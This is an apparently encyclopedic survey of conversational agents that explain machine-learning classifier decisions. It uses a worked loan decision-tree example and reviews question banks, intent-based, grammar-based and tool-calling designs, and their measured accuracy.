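# Conversational agents that explain machine-learning decisions: what kinds of questions they can and cannot answer

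## Classifiers, explanations and the loan example

A conversational explanation agent is a computer system that answers questions about a machine-learning model's decisions in ordinary language, over several turns. Someone whose loan application was rejected might ask why, whether a smaller debt would have helped, or what would get the application approved. These agents come from explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making the output of machine-learning models understandable to people. Whether an agent can answer a question depends on whether it recognises the question and whether some computation on the model yields the answer.

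The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as approved or refused. Each input is called an instance and consists of values for features such as income and debt. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) represents a classifier as a function *b* from a space of features to a set of class labels, so that *b*(*x*) is the predicted class of instance *x*. A learning algorithm produces this function from past cases with known outcomes, and developers then measure its accuracy by comparing its predictions with the true outcomes of other cases.

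### The lender's decision tree

Suppose a lender's classifier uses three features: annual income in thousands, debt in thousands, and years in the present job. The classifier is a decision tree, a branching series of tests whose first test is called the root. Each test, or split, sends the instance down one of its branches, and every branch eventually ends in a leaf, which holds a class.

```
income at least 40?
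├─ yes: debt at most 15?
│       ├─ yes: APPROVE
│       └─ no:  REFUSE
└─ no:  years in the job at least 5?
        ├─ yes: debt at most 5?
        │       ├─ yes: APPROVE
        │       └─ no:  REFUSE
        └─ no:  REFUSE
```

Ana has an income of 35, a debt of 10 and 3 years in her job. At the root, her income is below 40, so she goes down the "no" branch. The next test is years in the job, and 3 is less than 5, so she goes down "no" again and reaches a leaf marked REFUSE without any test of her debt.

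Each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule that joins its tests with "and". This tree has five leaves and so five rules, and every possible applicant falls under exactly one. Ana's rule is "if income is under 40 and years in the job are under 5, then refuse". *ReasonX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a tool for logical queries about decision trees, uses the path's rule as the explanation of a tree's prediction, as most rule-based methods do. In a tree learned from data, each leaf also has an estimated probability for each class, and the tree predicts the class with the highest one. The lender's tree omits these probabilities.

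A path is a correct explanation but not always the only one. Suppose the lender's tree tested debt before years in the job for low-income applicants. Every applicant would get the same decision as now, but Ana's path would be "income under 40 and debt over 5". State and colleagues compare the path rule with a stricter notion from formal logic, the sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of the instance's own feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are. Ana has two of these. An income of 35 with 3 years in the job guarantees refusal at any level of debt, and an income of 35 with a debt of 10 guarantees it after any number of years. An agent that reads out only her actual path gives her the first and leaves out the second, so she may think that two more years in the job would be enough to get the loan.

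The whole tree is a global explanation because it accounts for every decision the lender could make, while Ana's path is a local explanation that accounts only for hers. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, compares a local explanation to a doctor explaining one patient's diagnosis without reciting all of medicine. Local explanations can be shorter because some features stay fixed. With income fixed at 35, half of the lender's tree no longer applies, which leaves one condition: approve if years in the job are at least 5 and debt is at most 5.

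Most classifiers in use are far less readable than this. A neural network may combine its features through millions of learned weights, and even a decision tree becomes hard to follow once it is large. Guidotti and colleagues call a classifier a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind it and its output gives no clue to why it assigned one class rather than another. One remedy is a surrogate tree, a decision tree trained to imitate the black box, either on all inputs or only on those close to one instance. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same prediction as the black box, so a tree that agrees with a neural network on 930 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 93 per cent. Fidelity is separate from accuracy, since a surrogate can copy a bad classifier perfectly. If Ana's application is one of the 70 on which the two models disagree, the surrogate's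 path explains a decision that the lender did not make.

### Why explanation became a conversation

For most of the past decade, explanation methods produced one output per prediction, such as a rule, a bar chart of the features that counted most, or a heat map over an image. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people instead explain things to each other in conversation, taking into account what the listener already believes. They also explain contrastively, saying why one thing happened rather than another that the questioner had in mind. The designer of a fixed chart has to guess what that alternative is. If Ana wants to know why the lender refused her but approved a colleague on the same salary, a bar chart of her own features won't help her much.

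Weld argues that an ideal explainer would gather information about its user's background, because a house seeker denied a mortgage and a developer debugging the system have different concerns. Even with accurate information about the user, one explanation will probably not answer everything, because the person may have follow-up questions. Weld's paper therefore lists follow-up actions that an explanation system should support, including asking why the system did not predict some other class, restricting the explanation to one group of people, asking for the smallest change that would alter the output, and editing the input to see what happens.

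Practitioners also said they wanted to question explanations. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who regularly used explanation methods at work. Of the 26, 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation with an explanation, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on one, and 23 missed being able to ask their own questions. All but two brought up some form of dialogue before the interviewers did. However, this was a small group, and the dialogue they wanted might not help them.

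In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested whether discussing an explanation helps people understand it. They showed 120 people explanations of three image classifiers and asked which classifier would be the most accurate on new images. The classifiers made identical predictions on the images shown, so only someone who understood the explanations could tell. Half the participants then chatted about an explanation with what they believed was an AI system, while the other half spent 15 minutes rereading. With explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input, the share of correct choices rose from 38 to 53 per cent among those who chatted and from 37 to 40 per cent among those who reread. With heat maps from another method, Grad-CAM, the share rose from 82 to 92 per cent after chatting and fell from 81 to 79 per cent after rereading.

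However, human experts typed the answers, so the experiment provides no evidence that a machine can answer follow-up questions, though it is good evidence that they are worth answering. The 60 conversations produced 397 questions, which gives some idea of the demand. Many were basic, such as what a deep learning model is.

Another reason not to stop at one explanation is that people fill in what it leaves out. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants generally read the explanations correctly, but when they needed information that was missing, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. Ana could easily do the same. If a chart shows that her short time in the job counts against her, she may conclude that staying longer would get her the loan, even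 though no number of years is enough at her income and debt.

Research practice has been slow to follow. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) complain that researchers still study explanations as static artifacts, while the public increasingly encounters them in dialogue.

### From utterance to reply

Nearly all published agents follow the same four steps, though their implementations differ. First, the user says or types something. The agent then turns this into a request it recognises, which consists of a named operation and the details needed to run it. Ordinary program code runs the operation on the model or the data, and the agent puts the result into a reply.

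Suppose Ana types, "and if I paid everything off?" The agent parses this as a request to predict again for her instance with debt set to 0, and runs the altered instance through the tree. Her income is still under 40 and her years in the job are still under 5, so the predicted class is still "refused". The reply might read, "With no debt and everything else unchanged, the application would still fail."

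The four steps appear in actual designs. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed one module to understand the input, one to run the explanation and one to generate the response, with a graphical interface around them. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with a dialogue engine that interprets questions and words the answers, an execution component that constructs the explanations, and an interface. In the newer *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a single large language model does the second and fourth steps. It reads the question along with the conversation so far, picks a function, fills in the arguments, asks the user for any that are missing, and puts the returned result into words. Older agents use a separate component for each of these jobs.

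Xuan and colleagues, whose agent also keeps the third step separate from the language model, say they do this because an explanation computed on the actual classifier is less likely to be a fabrication than one a language model composes by itself. This safeguard does not cover every reply. In the procedure of Nguyen and colleagues, the language model first determines whether a question needs a function at all, and if not, it generates a reply from its training and the conversation. Such a reply may be sensible, but it is not based on any computation on the classifier.

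Each step can also fail on its own. Users often don't ask directly for what they want to know. In *Conversational Interfaces for Explainable AI*, Jentzsch, Höhn and Hochgeschwender asked seven researchers to chat with a service robot to learn what it could do. A person wrote the robot's replies. Only one researcher asked, "What can you do?" The others hinted, tested particular abilities or simply chatted. If an agent misreads the request, the user gets a correct answer to a question they did not ask, and may not be able to tell from the reply. The agent can also word the result inaccurately. Nguyen and colleagues therefore distinguish whether the reply is faithful to the computed result from whether the explanation method is faithful to the classifier, and they measure only the first.

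The agent can answer only the questions that its operations cover. Nguyen and colleagues supply eleven functions, based on an existing collection of questions that users ask. When a question fits none of them, someone has to write a new function, because even a fluent language model cannot give the result of a computation that nobody has provided.

### Four kinds of question

Ana's questions to the agent can take four forms, which call for different computations:

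- A why question asks for the grounds of a prediction already made: "Why did I not get the loan?"
- A what-if question names a change and asks for the resulting prediction: "What if my debt were 5?"
- A counterfactual question names the wanted prediction and asks which change would produce it: "What would have to be different for me to get the loan?"
- A symbolic counterfactual query is a counterfactual question whose terms or answer are conditions on features and not single altered instances: "If my income stays under 40, which debts and which lengths of time in the job would get me the loan?"

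The tree is enough to answer all four questions. Ana did not get the loan because her income is under 40 and she has been in the job for less than 5 years. With a debt of 5 she would still not get it. An income of 40 would be enough, with no change to her debt or years in the job. If her income stays under 40, she needs both a debt of at most 5 and at least 5 years in the job.

Authors do not always distinguish what-if questions from counterfactual questions. Weld uses "counterfactuals" and "what-if questions" interchangeably, and State and colleagues treat "what happens if the input changes that way?" and "how should the input change?" as questions that one kind of explanation answers. The difference matters considerably for an agent. It can answer a what-if question by running the classifier once on an altered instance, but a counterfactual question requires it to search for a change to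 the input that produces the outcome the user specified.

The step from the third kind to the fourth is less obvious, but State and colleagues illustrate it well. A small tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the temperature of the room and the extra temperature from a heater. Given a room at −10 degrees and a heater adding 20, most explanation tools can report that the water is liquid because the sum lies between 0 and 100. If the heater setting is unspecified, there is no instance to classify, but a user can still ask which settings would make the water liquid. The answer is a range, from 10 to 110 degrees.

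Ana's fourth question is of the same kind. She gives only a range for her income, leaves debt and years in the job open, and asks for every combination that works. She could also ask whether paying off debt alone would get her the loan, with her income and years in the job unchanged. It would not, at any level of debt. An agent that tried one debt level after another could not establish this without some way of covering all of them. The tree shows it directly, because her path reaches a refusal without testing debt. But the function that Nguyen and colleagues provide for counterfactual questions takes only an instance and a target class, so it cannot accept a condition such as "any income under 40".

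## What people ask about a model's decisions

Developers choose what an agent can do before anyone has talked to it, so they have to predict what people will ask. Many rely on the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank, a list of typical questions about AI systems. The list is based partly on users' questions and partly on what explanation methods could already do, so it is an imperfect guide to what people want to know.

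### The XAI Question Bank

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) began by sorting existing techniques by the form of explanation a user sees, and matched each form to the questions it could answer. They took four types of question (how, why, why not and what if) from earlier research on context-aware software, and drew two more, "how to be that" and "how to still be this", from the techniques. They then added questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance, for a total of nine categories.

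| Category | Example for the lender's classifier |
|---|---|
| Input | Which past applications did it learn from? |
| Output | What does "refuse" mean in practice? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? |
| How | How does it decide on applications in general? |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? |
| Why not | Why did it not approve me? |
| What if | What would it decide if my debt were 5? |
| How to be that | What would have to change for it to approve me? |
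| How to still be this | How far could my income rise with the decision unchanged? |

"How to be that" is the counterfactual question, in which a person wants to know how an instance would have to change to get a different prediction. In "How to still be this", the person wants to know how much the instance can change without changing the prediction. The natural answer is a range, as it is for a symbolic counterfactual query.

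Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products at IBM. The interviewees first listed questions that their users asked, then went through cards showing the categories. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Another 22 made sense only for a particular product, such as a request for the summary of an article. The remaining 24 added five new forms of question, including how the system will change over time and what a technical term means.

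Why questions came up for every product, and interviewees often ranked them first. They recalled only three user questions of the what-if, "how to be that" and "how to still be this" types combined. This is only weak evidence that people don't want such answers, because few commercial products offered them at the time, and Liao and colleagues point out that demand can change once people know a kind of explanation exists. The answer to a why question can also prompt a what-if question. One interviewee complained that a LIME explanation might give a garment's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, when she next wanted to know whether a skinny cut would sell.

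The interviewees were also reporting other people's questions, and all of them worked for one company. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) studied users directly. They recorded 12 art historians thinking aloud while searching museum collections with an AI image-retrieval tool, and compared their remarks with the 49 questions then in the bank. They found eleven questions that the bank lacked. Some, such as how many images the tool can recommend, have little bearing on a loan classifier, but others, such as who is responsible for the system, are relevant to one. The researchers also had trouble telling existing questions apart, and often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?"

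### Questions to a Titanic chatbot

Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, built a conversational agent and recorded what people typed to it. The agent used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to estimate a passenger's chance of surviving the sinking of the Titanic. Users could describe a passenger or choose one of two predefined passengers, then get a prediction, a chart of how much each feature contributed to it, or a curve showing how the prediction varied with one feature.

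The agent sorted each message into one of 40 intents, which are categories such as stating an age or asking a what-if question. It learned to do this from 874 example sentences. Kuźba and Biecek took some of these from early conversations, which also gave them ideas for new intents. They excluded those conversations from their analysis.

The analysis covers two weeks of use. After removing irrelevant conversations and those with fewer than three user messages, Kuźba and Biecek had 621 conversations containing 5,675 messages. They grouped similar questions by hand and counted the conversations in which each type occurred:

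| Type of question | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Why | 73 |
| What if | 72 |
| What do you know about me? | 57 |
| Questions about the dataset | 54 |
| Importance of features | 31 |
| How to improve the prediction | 24 |
| Comparison of groups, such as men and women | 22 |
| Who has the best or worst chance | 20 |
| The model itself, such as its algorithm | 14 |
| Why two passengers' predictions differ | 1 |

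A button suggested "What do you know about me?", so only the other counts reflect what people thought of asking. Why questions, the most frequent type, occurred in only 12 per cent of conversations. The counts in the table add up to 368, so at least 253 of the 621 conversations contained none of these questions. People presumably did much of their typing to describe passengers and ask for predictions.

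The setting probably affected the counts too. Most participants came from the data science community, which may explain their interest in the dataset, and some may have seen a demonstration of the chatbot first. More importantly, participants asking about survival on the Titanic could not use the answers to change an outcome of their own. A refused loan applicant like Ana has a real reason to ask how to get a different outcome, so the 24 conversations out of 621 are weak evidence of how often such applicants would ask.

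The agent's design rules out several kinds of question, though Kuźba and Biecek don't list the ones it failed to answer. The contribution chart and the one-feature curve don't search for a change that would produce a wanted outcome, so the agent could not compute an answer to "what should I do to survive". They also don't find the passenger with the best chance. A one-feature curve can't show the effect of two changes at once, such as being older and travelling in a different class. Some users got round such limits by entering one passenger after another and comparing the predictions themselves. Others asked about nationality, race or income, which the model did not use. An agent can say that a feature is not an input, but it cannot compute that feature's effect on the model's predictions.

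People leave some questions unasked because they don't know how to phrase them. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a pilot study of an agent that explains automated planning. Lay users often struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range, so the researchers added a component that suggests questions. A log of users' questions therefore probably leaves out some of what they would want to know if they knew what they could ask. Other users first need to understand basic concepts. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), lay users' questions fell into three groups: general concepts, the explanation on the screen, and requests that went beyond it, such as for a different explanation. The group on general concepts had 87 questions, including "What is an explanation method?"

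### Which questions agents address

Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond one-shot explanations*, reviewed the agents themselves. They found 1,339 publications in a February 2023 search and narrowed them to 15, including the Titanic chatbot. They sorted the questions each system addressed into the bank's categories. Twelve systems addressed "why" questions, four addressed "why not" and four addressed "how". Only one addressed the model's performance, and none addressed "how to be that" or "how to still be this".

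"How to be that" is absent partly because of how the reviewers classified answers. At least one of the 15 agents, a loan agent by Sokol and Flach, gives counterfactual explanations, but Mindlin and colleagues count these as answers to why questions. That is reasonable, since telling Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 40 helps explain the refusal. But an agent that gives her this example may not let her ask for a different one.

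Mindlin and colleagues also found no system that could detect a false assumption in a question. Ana might ask, "How much debt do I have to pay off to get the loan?" when no amount would be enough. A good answer has to correct her assumption that paying off debt would get her the loan.

Research on explanation methods had a similar imbalance. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (Shen and Huang, 2021) compared 43 questions from the bank with the forms of explanation in 218 papers on language processing. Forms that could answer "why this prediction?" accounted for about 75 per cent of the work, and those that could answer "how should this instance change to get a different prediction?" for about 1 per cent. The papers date from 2015 to 2020, so the figures don't reflect later work on counterfactuals.

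### What coverage leaves out

TalkToModel, which is not among the 15 systems, appears to do far better. It translates users' questions into a formal language, called its grammar, and Slack and colleagues report that this grammar supports 30 of 31 questions from the bank. They checked this by writing a formal request for each question, which shows that a suitable request exists but not that the agent would produce it from a user's own wording.

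The total of 31 also leaves out what Slack and colleagues call socio-technical questions, such as what results other people have had with the system. Several other questions in Shen and Huang's list of 43 have no counterpart among the 30, including where the data came from, what its biases are, and which feature must be present to guarantee the prediction. The last is close to asking for a sufficient reason, such as Ana's income of 35 together with her 3 years in the job.

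A bigger problem is that each entry in the bank is a template for many specific questions. Slack and colleagues support "How should instance A change to get a different prediction Q?" with a request that specifies the instance, the number of counterfactual explanations to generate and the desired class. Suppose Ana asks, "How can I get the loan without a higher income?" Her question is of the supported type, but the request cannot include her condition. She could ask for many counterfactuals and discard those that change her income. If none remained, she could not tell whether no such change existed or the search had missed it. In this case one does exist, because she would get the loan with a smaller debt and more years in her job.

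Ana's application has three features, so there are 2³ − 1 = 7 sets of features that she might be willing to change. The request can express only one of these, the set of all three. With eleven features there would be 2,047 sets, and the request could still express only one. These counts leave out any limits she might add, such as keeping her debt above 3.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a loan agent with eleven features, built around the question bank's categories. The agent matches "how to be that" to a fixed query, which takes no input from the user and asks for the minimum change in the applicant's profile that would switch the prediction. The what-if query does accept new feature values, so an applicant could look for an acceptable change by trial and error, but the agent would not do the searching.

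Even when a question fits, the answer may be wrong. The question bank includes one about the range of values a feature can take without changing the prediction. To answer it, TalkToModel generates 100 counterfactual explanations and summarises the smallest changes to that feature. If Ana asks about income, the lowest approved income in the sample might be 41, which is close to the true threshold of 40. If she asks about years in the job, the sample might include an approved case with 5 years and a debt of 5. Looking only at the 5 years would suggest that she would be approved after working that long, but with her present income and debt she would be refused regardless of her years in the job.

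Studies that take their questions from a list are unlikely to reveal these gaps. In *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024), three researchers who had applied for loans themselves chose the six questions that users could ask a loan chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave participants questions built from templates in the question bank's categories, with features and values filled in at random. Such studies can show whether people get answers to the chosen questions, but give them little chance to ask others.

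### Four tests

Whether an agent can answer a question therefore comes down to four separate tests:

1. Can the user express the question, including its conditions, as a request that the agent can run?
2. Does the agent compute the answer from the model?
3. Is the answer correct for the model?
4. Does the user understand it?

Suppose Ana asks again whether paying off debt alone would get her the loan. An agent that accepts only an instance and a target class fails the first test because she can't tell it to change only her debt. It might return an example with a higher income, which doesn't answer her question.

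A language model without access to the classifier could accept her question as worded and reply that lenders generally prefer smaller debts. That reply fails the second test, even if lenders do prefer them. The test needs a small adjustment for questions about the training data or who runs the system, because those answers have to come from the data or from documentation.

Another agent might run the classifier with debts of 0, 5 and 10, get three refusals and answer no. The answer comes from the model and happens to be correct, but with a different classifier the same method could miss an approval at a value the agent skipped. The third test concerns only what the classifier does, so an accurate account of its refusals passes even if the lender's tree refuses people who would have repaid.

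Finally, Ana might receive a correct "no" and wrongly conclude that debt plays no part in the decision, when it would count once she had been in the job for five years. To see whether people notice such limits, Xuan and colleagues asked their interviewees four questions about each explanation, including some that it could not answer. Someone who understands an explanation should be able to tell which questions it cannot answer.

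## How an agent turns a question into a computation

The questions a user can turn into requests depend mostly on how the agent interprets ordinary language. Early agents sort each message into fixed categories or match it to a question on a list. TalkToModel translates it into a small formal language, and newer agents often use a large language model to choose from a set of tools. Ana's question "How can I get the loan without a higher income?" is a useful test of all four designs because people can easily understand it, but most agents cannot represent it.

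### Fixed intents

Agents such as Kuźba and Biecek's Titanic chatbot sort messages into categories called intents. Developers write example sentences for each intent, train a text classifier on them, and attach code to each intent. The code often needs details from the message, which go into named slots. For example, "What if my debt were 5?" has the what-if intent, with "debt" in the feature slot and 5 in the value slot.

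*From Black Boxes to Conversations* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2022) describes another early agent, a rule-based chatbot by Werner, as limited to tabular data and a small set of predefined questions.

An agent built on intents can't answer a question that its developers did not anticipate. Ana's question would probably fall under an intent for getting a different result. If that intent had no slot for features that must stay fixed, the code would run as if she had set no condition.

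Slots can hold any number, but they don't help with questions built from other questions. Answering "Which features matter most for the people you would approve if their debts were 5 lower?" means changing the debts, predicting the outcomes, selecting the approved people and ranking the features, with each step using the result of the one before, so the question would need its own intent. Ten operations make 100 ordered pairs and 1,000 ordered triples, which is too many to write example sentences for.

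Intents work well for simple questions, though. *INTERROLANG*, by Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, adapted TalkToModel to text classifiers and compared an intent classifier and slot tagger with two language models that wrote out the whole request. On questions people had typed during a user study, the intent design produced exactly the right request 79 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 67 to 76 per cent for the language models. The intent design also used the smallest of the three models. Six of the eight operations that *INTERROLANG* added work on a single text, so there was little to combine.

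### Matching to a reference question

Nguyen and colleagues' X-Agent matches each message to one of 73 reference questions from the XAI Question Bank. It first replaces the names of features and classes with placeholders, so that "How could I change only Occupation to get >50K?" becomes "How could I change only <feature> to get <class>?" A language model then converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability of each reference question. The agent picks the most probable one and runs the method assigned to it. This method may be a simple look-up, as for a question about sample size, or a search for a counterfactual explanation, as for "Why P instead of Q?"

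To train the matcher, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3 paraphrase the reference questions and kept the paraphrases that human annotators judged similar enough. The matcher chose correctly for 72 per cent of all questions and for 85 per cent of those that need an explanation method. When trained on the reference questions alone, it scored 55 and 67 per cent. However, the test questions also came from the question bank and GPT-3, so these figures may not hold for questions that users type.

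Because the list includes a question about changing one feature, Ana can ask X-Agent whether changing only her debt would get her the loan. Her question about avoiding a higher income becomes "How can I get <class> without a higher <feature>?" with placeholders, and no reference question has that meaning. The closest in wording may well be the one about changing a single feature. If the matcher chose that, the agent would search for a higher income, which she had ruled out.

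X-Agent also assumes that users refer to features by their exact names in the dataset, so it would not recognise "what I owe" as debt. It keeps no record of the conversation, so every question has to be complete in itself. Ana could not follow a question about a debt of 5 with "and if it were 2?"

An agent may recognise a question and still lack a method for answering it. For 12 of the 73 reference questions, Nguyen and colleagues found no method that met their criteria, which included having public code and working with several types of model. Two of the 12 are requests for something close to a sufficient reason.

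### Parsing into a formal grammar

TalkToModel does not choose from a list of whole questions. A language model translates each message into a request that follows the rules of the system's grammar. One operation can take the result of another as its input, so a few operations yield a great many requests. Slack and colleagues define 24 operations, of which these are the main ones:

| Operation and arguments | Result |
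|---|---|
| filter(dataset, feature, value, comparison) | The instances that meet a condition |
| change(dataset, feature, value, variation) | The same instances with a feature raised, lowered or set |
| predict(dataset) | The predicted classes |
| likelihood(dataset) | The probability of each class |
| explain(dataset, method, class) | Feature relevance scores |
| important(dataset, feature) | One feature's rank by relevance |
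| topk(dataset, k) | The *k* most relevant features |
| interaction(dataset) | How features affect the prediction jointly |
| cfe(dataset, number, class) | A given number of counterfactual explanations |
| mistakes(dataset) | Patterns in the classifier's errors |
| score(dataset, metric) | Accuracy or another measure of performance |
| statistic(dataset, metric, feature) | A summary of a feature, such as its average |
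| and(op1, op2), or(op1, op2) | A combination of two operations |
| prev_filter(conversation) | The conditions used last |
| prev_operation(conversation) | The other operations used last |

Here "dataset" can mean all the data, a group or a single instance. Suppose the lender's data contains four applicants:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 35 | 10 | 3 |
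| Ben | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| Carla | 38 | 5 | 7 |
| Dan | 55 | 12 | 2 |

A loan officer asks, "What do you predict for people earning under 40, and what if their debts fell by 5?" With the operations above, this becomes two requests:

```
predict(filter(applicants, income, 40, less than))

predict(change(filter(applicants, income, 40, less than),
               debt, 5, decrease))
```

The program runs its innermost step first, the filter, which selects Ana, Ben and Carla. The lender's tree refuses Ana because of her short time in the job and Ben because his debt is over 5, and it approves Carla. For the second request, the program selects the same three people and lowers their debts to 5, 3 and 0. The tree still refuses Ana but now approves Ben as well as Carla. The agent puts the figures into a prewritten reply, giving one approval in three before the change and two in three after it.

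The language model writes requests in a form that resembles English, because Slack and colleagues found that this made the translation considerably more accurate. For example, it translates "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" into "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3".

Next the loan officer asks, "What if they fell by only 2?" without naming the group or the feature. The correct request is predict(change(prev_filter(conversation), debt, 2, decrease)), where prev_filter retrieves the condition "income under 40" from earlier in the conversation. Ben's debt is now 6, so the tree again predicts a refusal for him. If the previous request had itself used prev_filter, the program would keep searching backwards until it reached the original condition. For a question such as "And for people earning over 40?", the request contains a new filter and uses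 prev_operation to retrieve the rest.

### Guided decoding and its limits

A language model writes a request one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Without constraints, it might filter on "salary", which is not a feature of the lender's data, and the request would fail. Guided decoding prevents this by giving zero probability to every token that the grammar does not allow at that point. The model can then write only "income", "debt" or "years in the job" where the request needs a feature name, and only a number from the user's message where it needs a value for that feature.

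This guarantees that a request will run, but not that it matches the question. The model can only write requests that the grammar allows, so when the grammar cannot express a question, the model may write a valid request for something else. It would probably turn Ana's question into an ordinary cfe request and leave out her condition.

The grammar excludes some simpler questions too. "What if I halved my debt?" contains no number, so Ana would have to do the arithmetic herself and ask about a debt of 5. A filter can compare a feature with a value but not with another feature, so the loan officer cannot ask about people who owe more than half their income.

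### How accurately TalkToModel parses

To teach the language model a new dataset's grammar, TalkToModel fills 687 templates with the dataset's own features and values, which produces 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and requests. Slack and colleagues tested the result on data about credit, reoffending and diabetes. For each dataset they wrote 50 questions with the correct requests, then paid crowd workers to rephrase them. After removing poor rephrasings they had between 146 and about 200 questions per dataset. A request counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The best model, T5 Large, had these percentages correct:

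| Dataset | All questions | Familiar combinations of operations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 63.5 | 74.6 | 44.6 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 66.4 | 76.9 | 24.1 |
| Diabetes | 76.8 | 84.4 | 51.2 |

The last column matters most, because free combination is the main advantage of a grammar over a list of intents. The model usually got a combination wrong when the training data did not contain it. The worst figure comes from only 29 questions, of which the model parsed seven correctly. Exact matching may also have rejected some requests that would have given the right answer.

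All the test questions began as ones the grammar could express, so the results don't show how the system handles questions the grammar can't express. The user study has the same limitation. Slack and colleagues counted only six unresolved messages out of more than 1,000, but the participants were working on set questions that the system could answer.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because T5 Large is a small language model by current standards. Slack and colleagues also tried larger models, which they gave only a few examples and no further training. These did worse than T5 Large, with at most 44.7 per cent correct.

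### Choosing from a set of tools

In newer agents, a general-purpose language model picks the function and fills in its arguments without any training for the task. Developers only have to give the model the name, purpose and arguments of each available function, or tool.

*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this type with 20 functions, built for a model that forecasts a building's electricity use. In one test case, the user asks to see record 38 and then types, "What is the prediction and how to change it?" The agent should call predict_one(id=38) and cfes_one(id=38), which produces counterfactual explanations. It needs no counterpart to prev_filter, because the language model finds the number 38 in the conversation. The agent must also write a sentence saying what it is about to do, which gives the user a chance to notice a misreading.

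Krjutškov and colleagues measured how often four inexpensive language models produced exactly the right calls on two sets of 100 questions. The best, Gemini-2.5-Flash, was right on 94 per cent of the first set and 93 per cent of the second. Its predecessor, Gemini-2.0-Flash, scored 88 and 91 per cent, and GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B both scored between 74 and 79 per cent.

The 94 per cent is probably an advance on TalkToModel's 76.8, as the researchers claim, but the two figures come from different questions about different functions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement. The researchers used language models to generate 80 of the 100 questions in each set, then checked and corrected them. With the same functions and questions, changing the language model shifted the result by up to 20 percentage points, so much of the gain over TalkToModel may come from better language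 models rather than the change of design.

The agent in *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) plans a sequence of tools, each of which can use the results of earlier ones. Three copies of a language model each propose a plan, and another call to the model merges the three plans into one. The user sees the merged plan as a list and can add, remove or reorder steps before running it. If the plan includes a prediction and the user has left out any of its inputs, the agent asks for them. After the tools run, the language model reasons over their results to produce an answer.

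Vanbrabant and colleagues tried ECHO on three models without editing any plans, and their examples show errors at several points. When they asked why a man was at risk of heart disease, ECHO proposed three plans, each with a plausible justification, but only one would have led to a correct answer. In a conversation about a movie recommender, rerunning a correct plan did not always produce a correct or helpful answer.

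ECHO's most revealing error involved a decision tree for heart disease. The agent had used a tool that returns the whole tree to describe what would improve a patient's result. When the researchers then asked what would happen if the patient's blood pressure changed to 110, the prediction switched to "not at risk" with 93 per cent certainty. ECHO had missed this change, which it should have been able to find in the tree. The tool had retrieved the right information, but the language model still had to interpret it.

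A language model can easily parse Ana's condition, but it can pass on only what a function accepts. In the electricity example, cfes_one accepts only a record number. If a lender's agent had only a function like that, the language model would have to drop her condition or tell her that it could not be applied.

ECHO can partly get round this with a tool that has the language model write a short program to search the data. The program could look for approved applicants who earn no more than Ana. This allows for conditions that no developer anticipated, but the search covers only people in the table. Even if it found nobody, some combination of debt and years in the job might still get her the loan. The table may also record past decisions that differ from what the classifier would predict.

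### Answers without a computation

Some agents answer questions without running any computation on the model they explain. *Conversational Explanations* describes one such agent, EMCEE, a language model that answers follow-up questions about explanations of image classifiers. EMCEE receives a description of the classifier and the explanation method, along with an example explanation, and bases its replies on these and its general knowledge.

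The researchers had few real conversations to train the model on, so they had it generate its own training conversations. A second model, trained to recognise false statements, removed suspect answers, including the answer that the heat-map method Grad-CAM had no limitations. This filter classified only 79.5 per cent of test sentences correctly, so some false answers probably remained in the training data.

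Three annotators then checked a sample of EMCEE's answers to real users. They rated 83 per cent as factually correct for general questions about AI, 87 per cent for questions about the explanation on the screen and 80 per cent for questions that went beyond it. Without the extra training, the same language model scored 70 to 77 per cent. Each figure is based on only ten answers, but an error rate of 13 to 20 per cent is high for a system whose users mostly can't check its answers.

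An agent should answer a question such as "What is a deep learning model?" from general knowledge, since no computation on the classifier would help. But if someone asks how the classifier would treat an image in which part of the animal is hidden, the only reliable way to find out is to run the classifier on such an image. A language model can offer a sensible guess about classifiers in general, but this one might behave differently.

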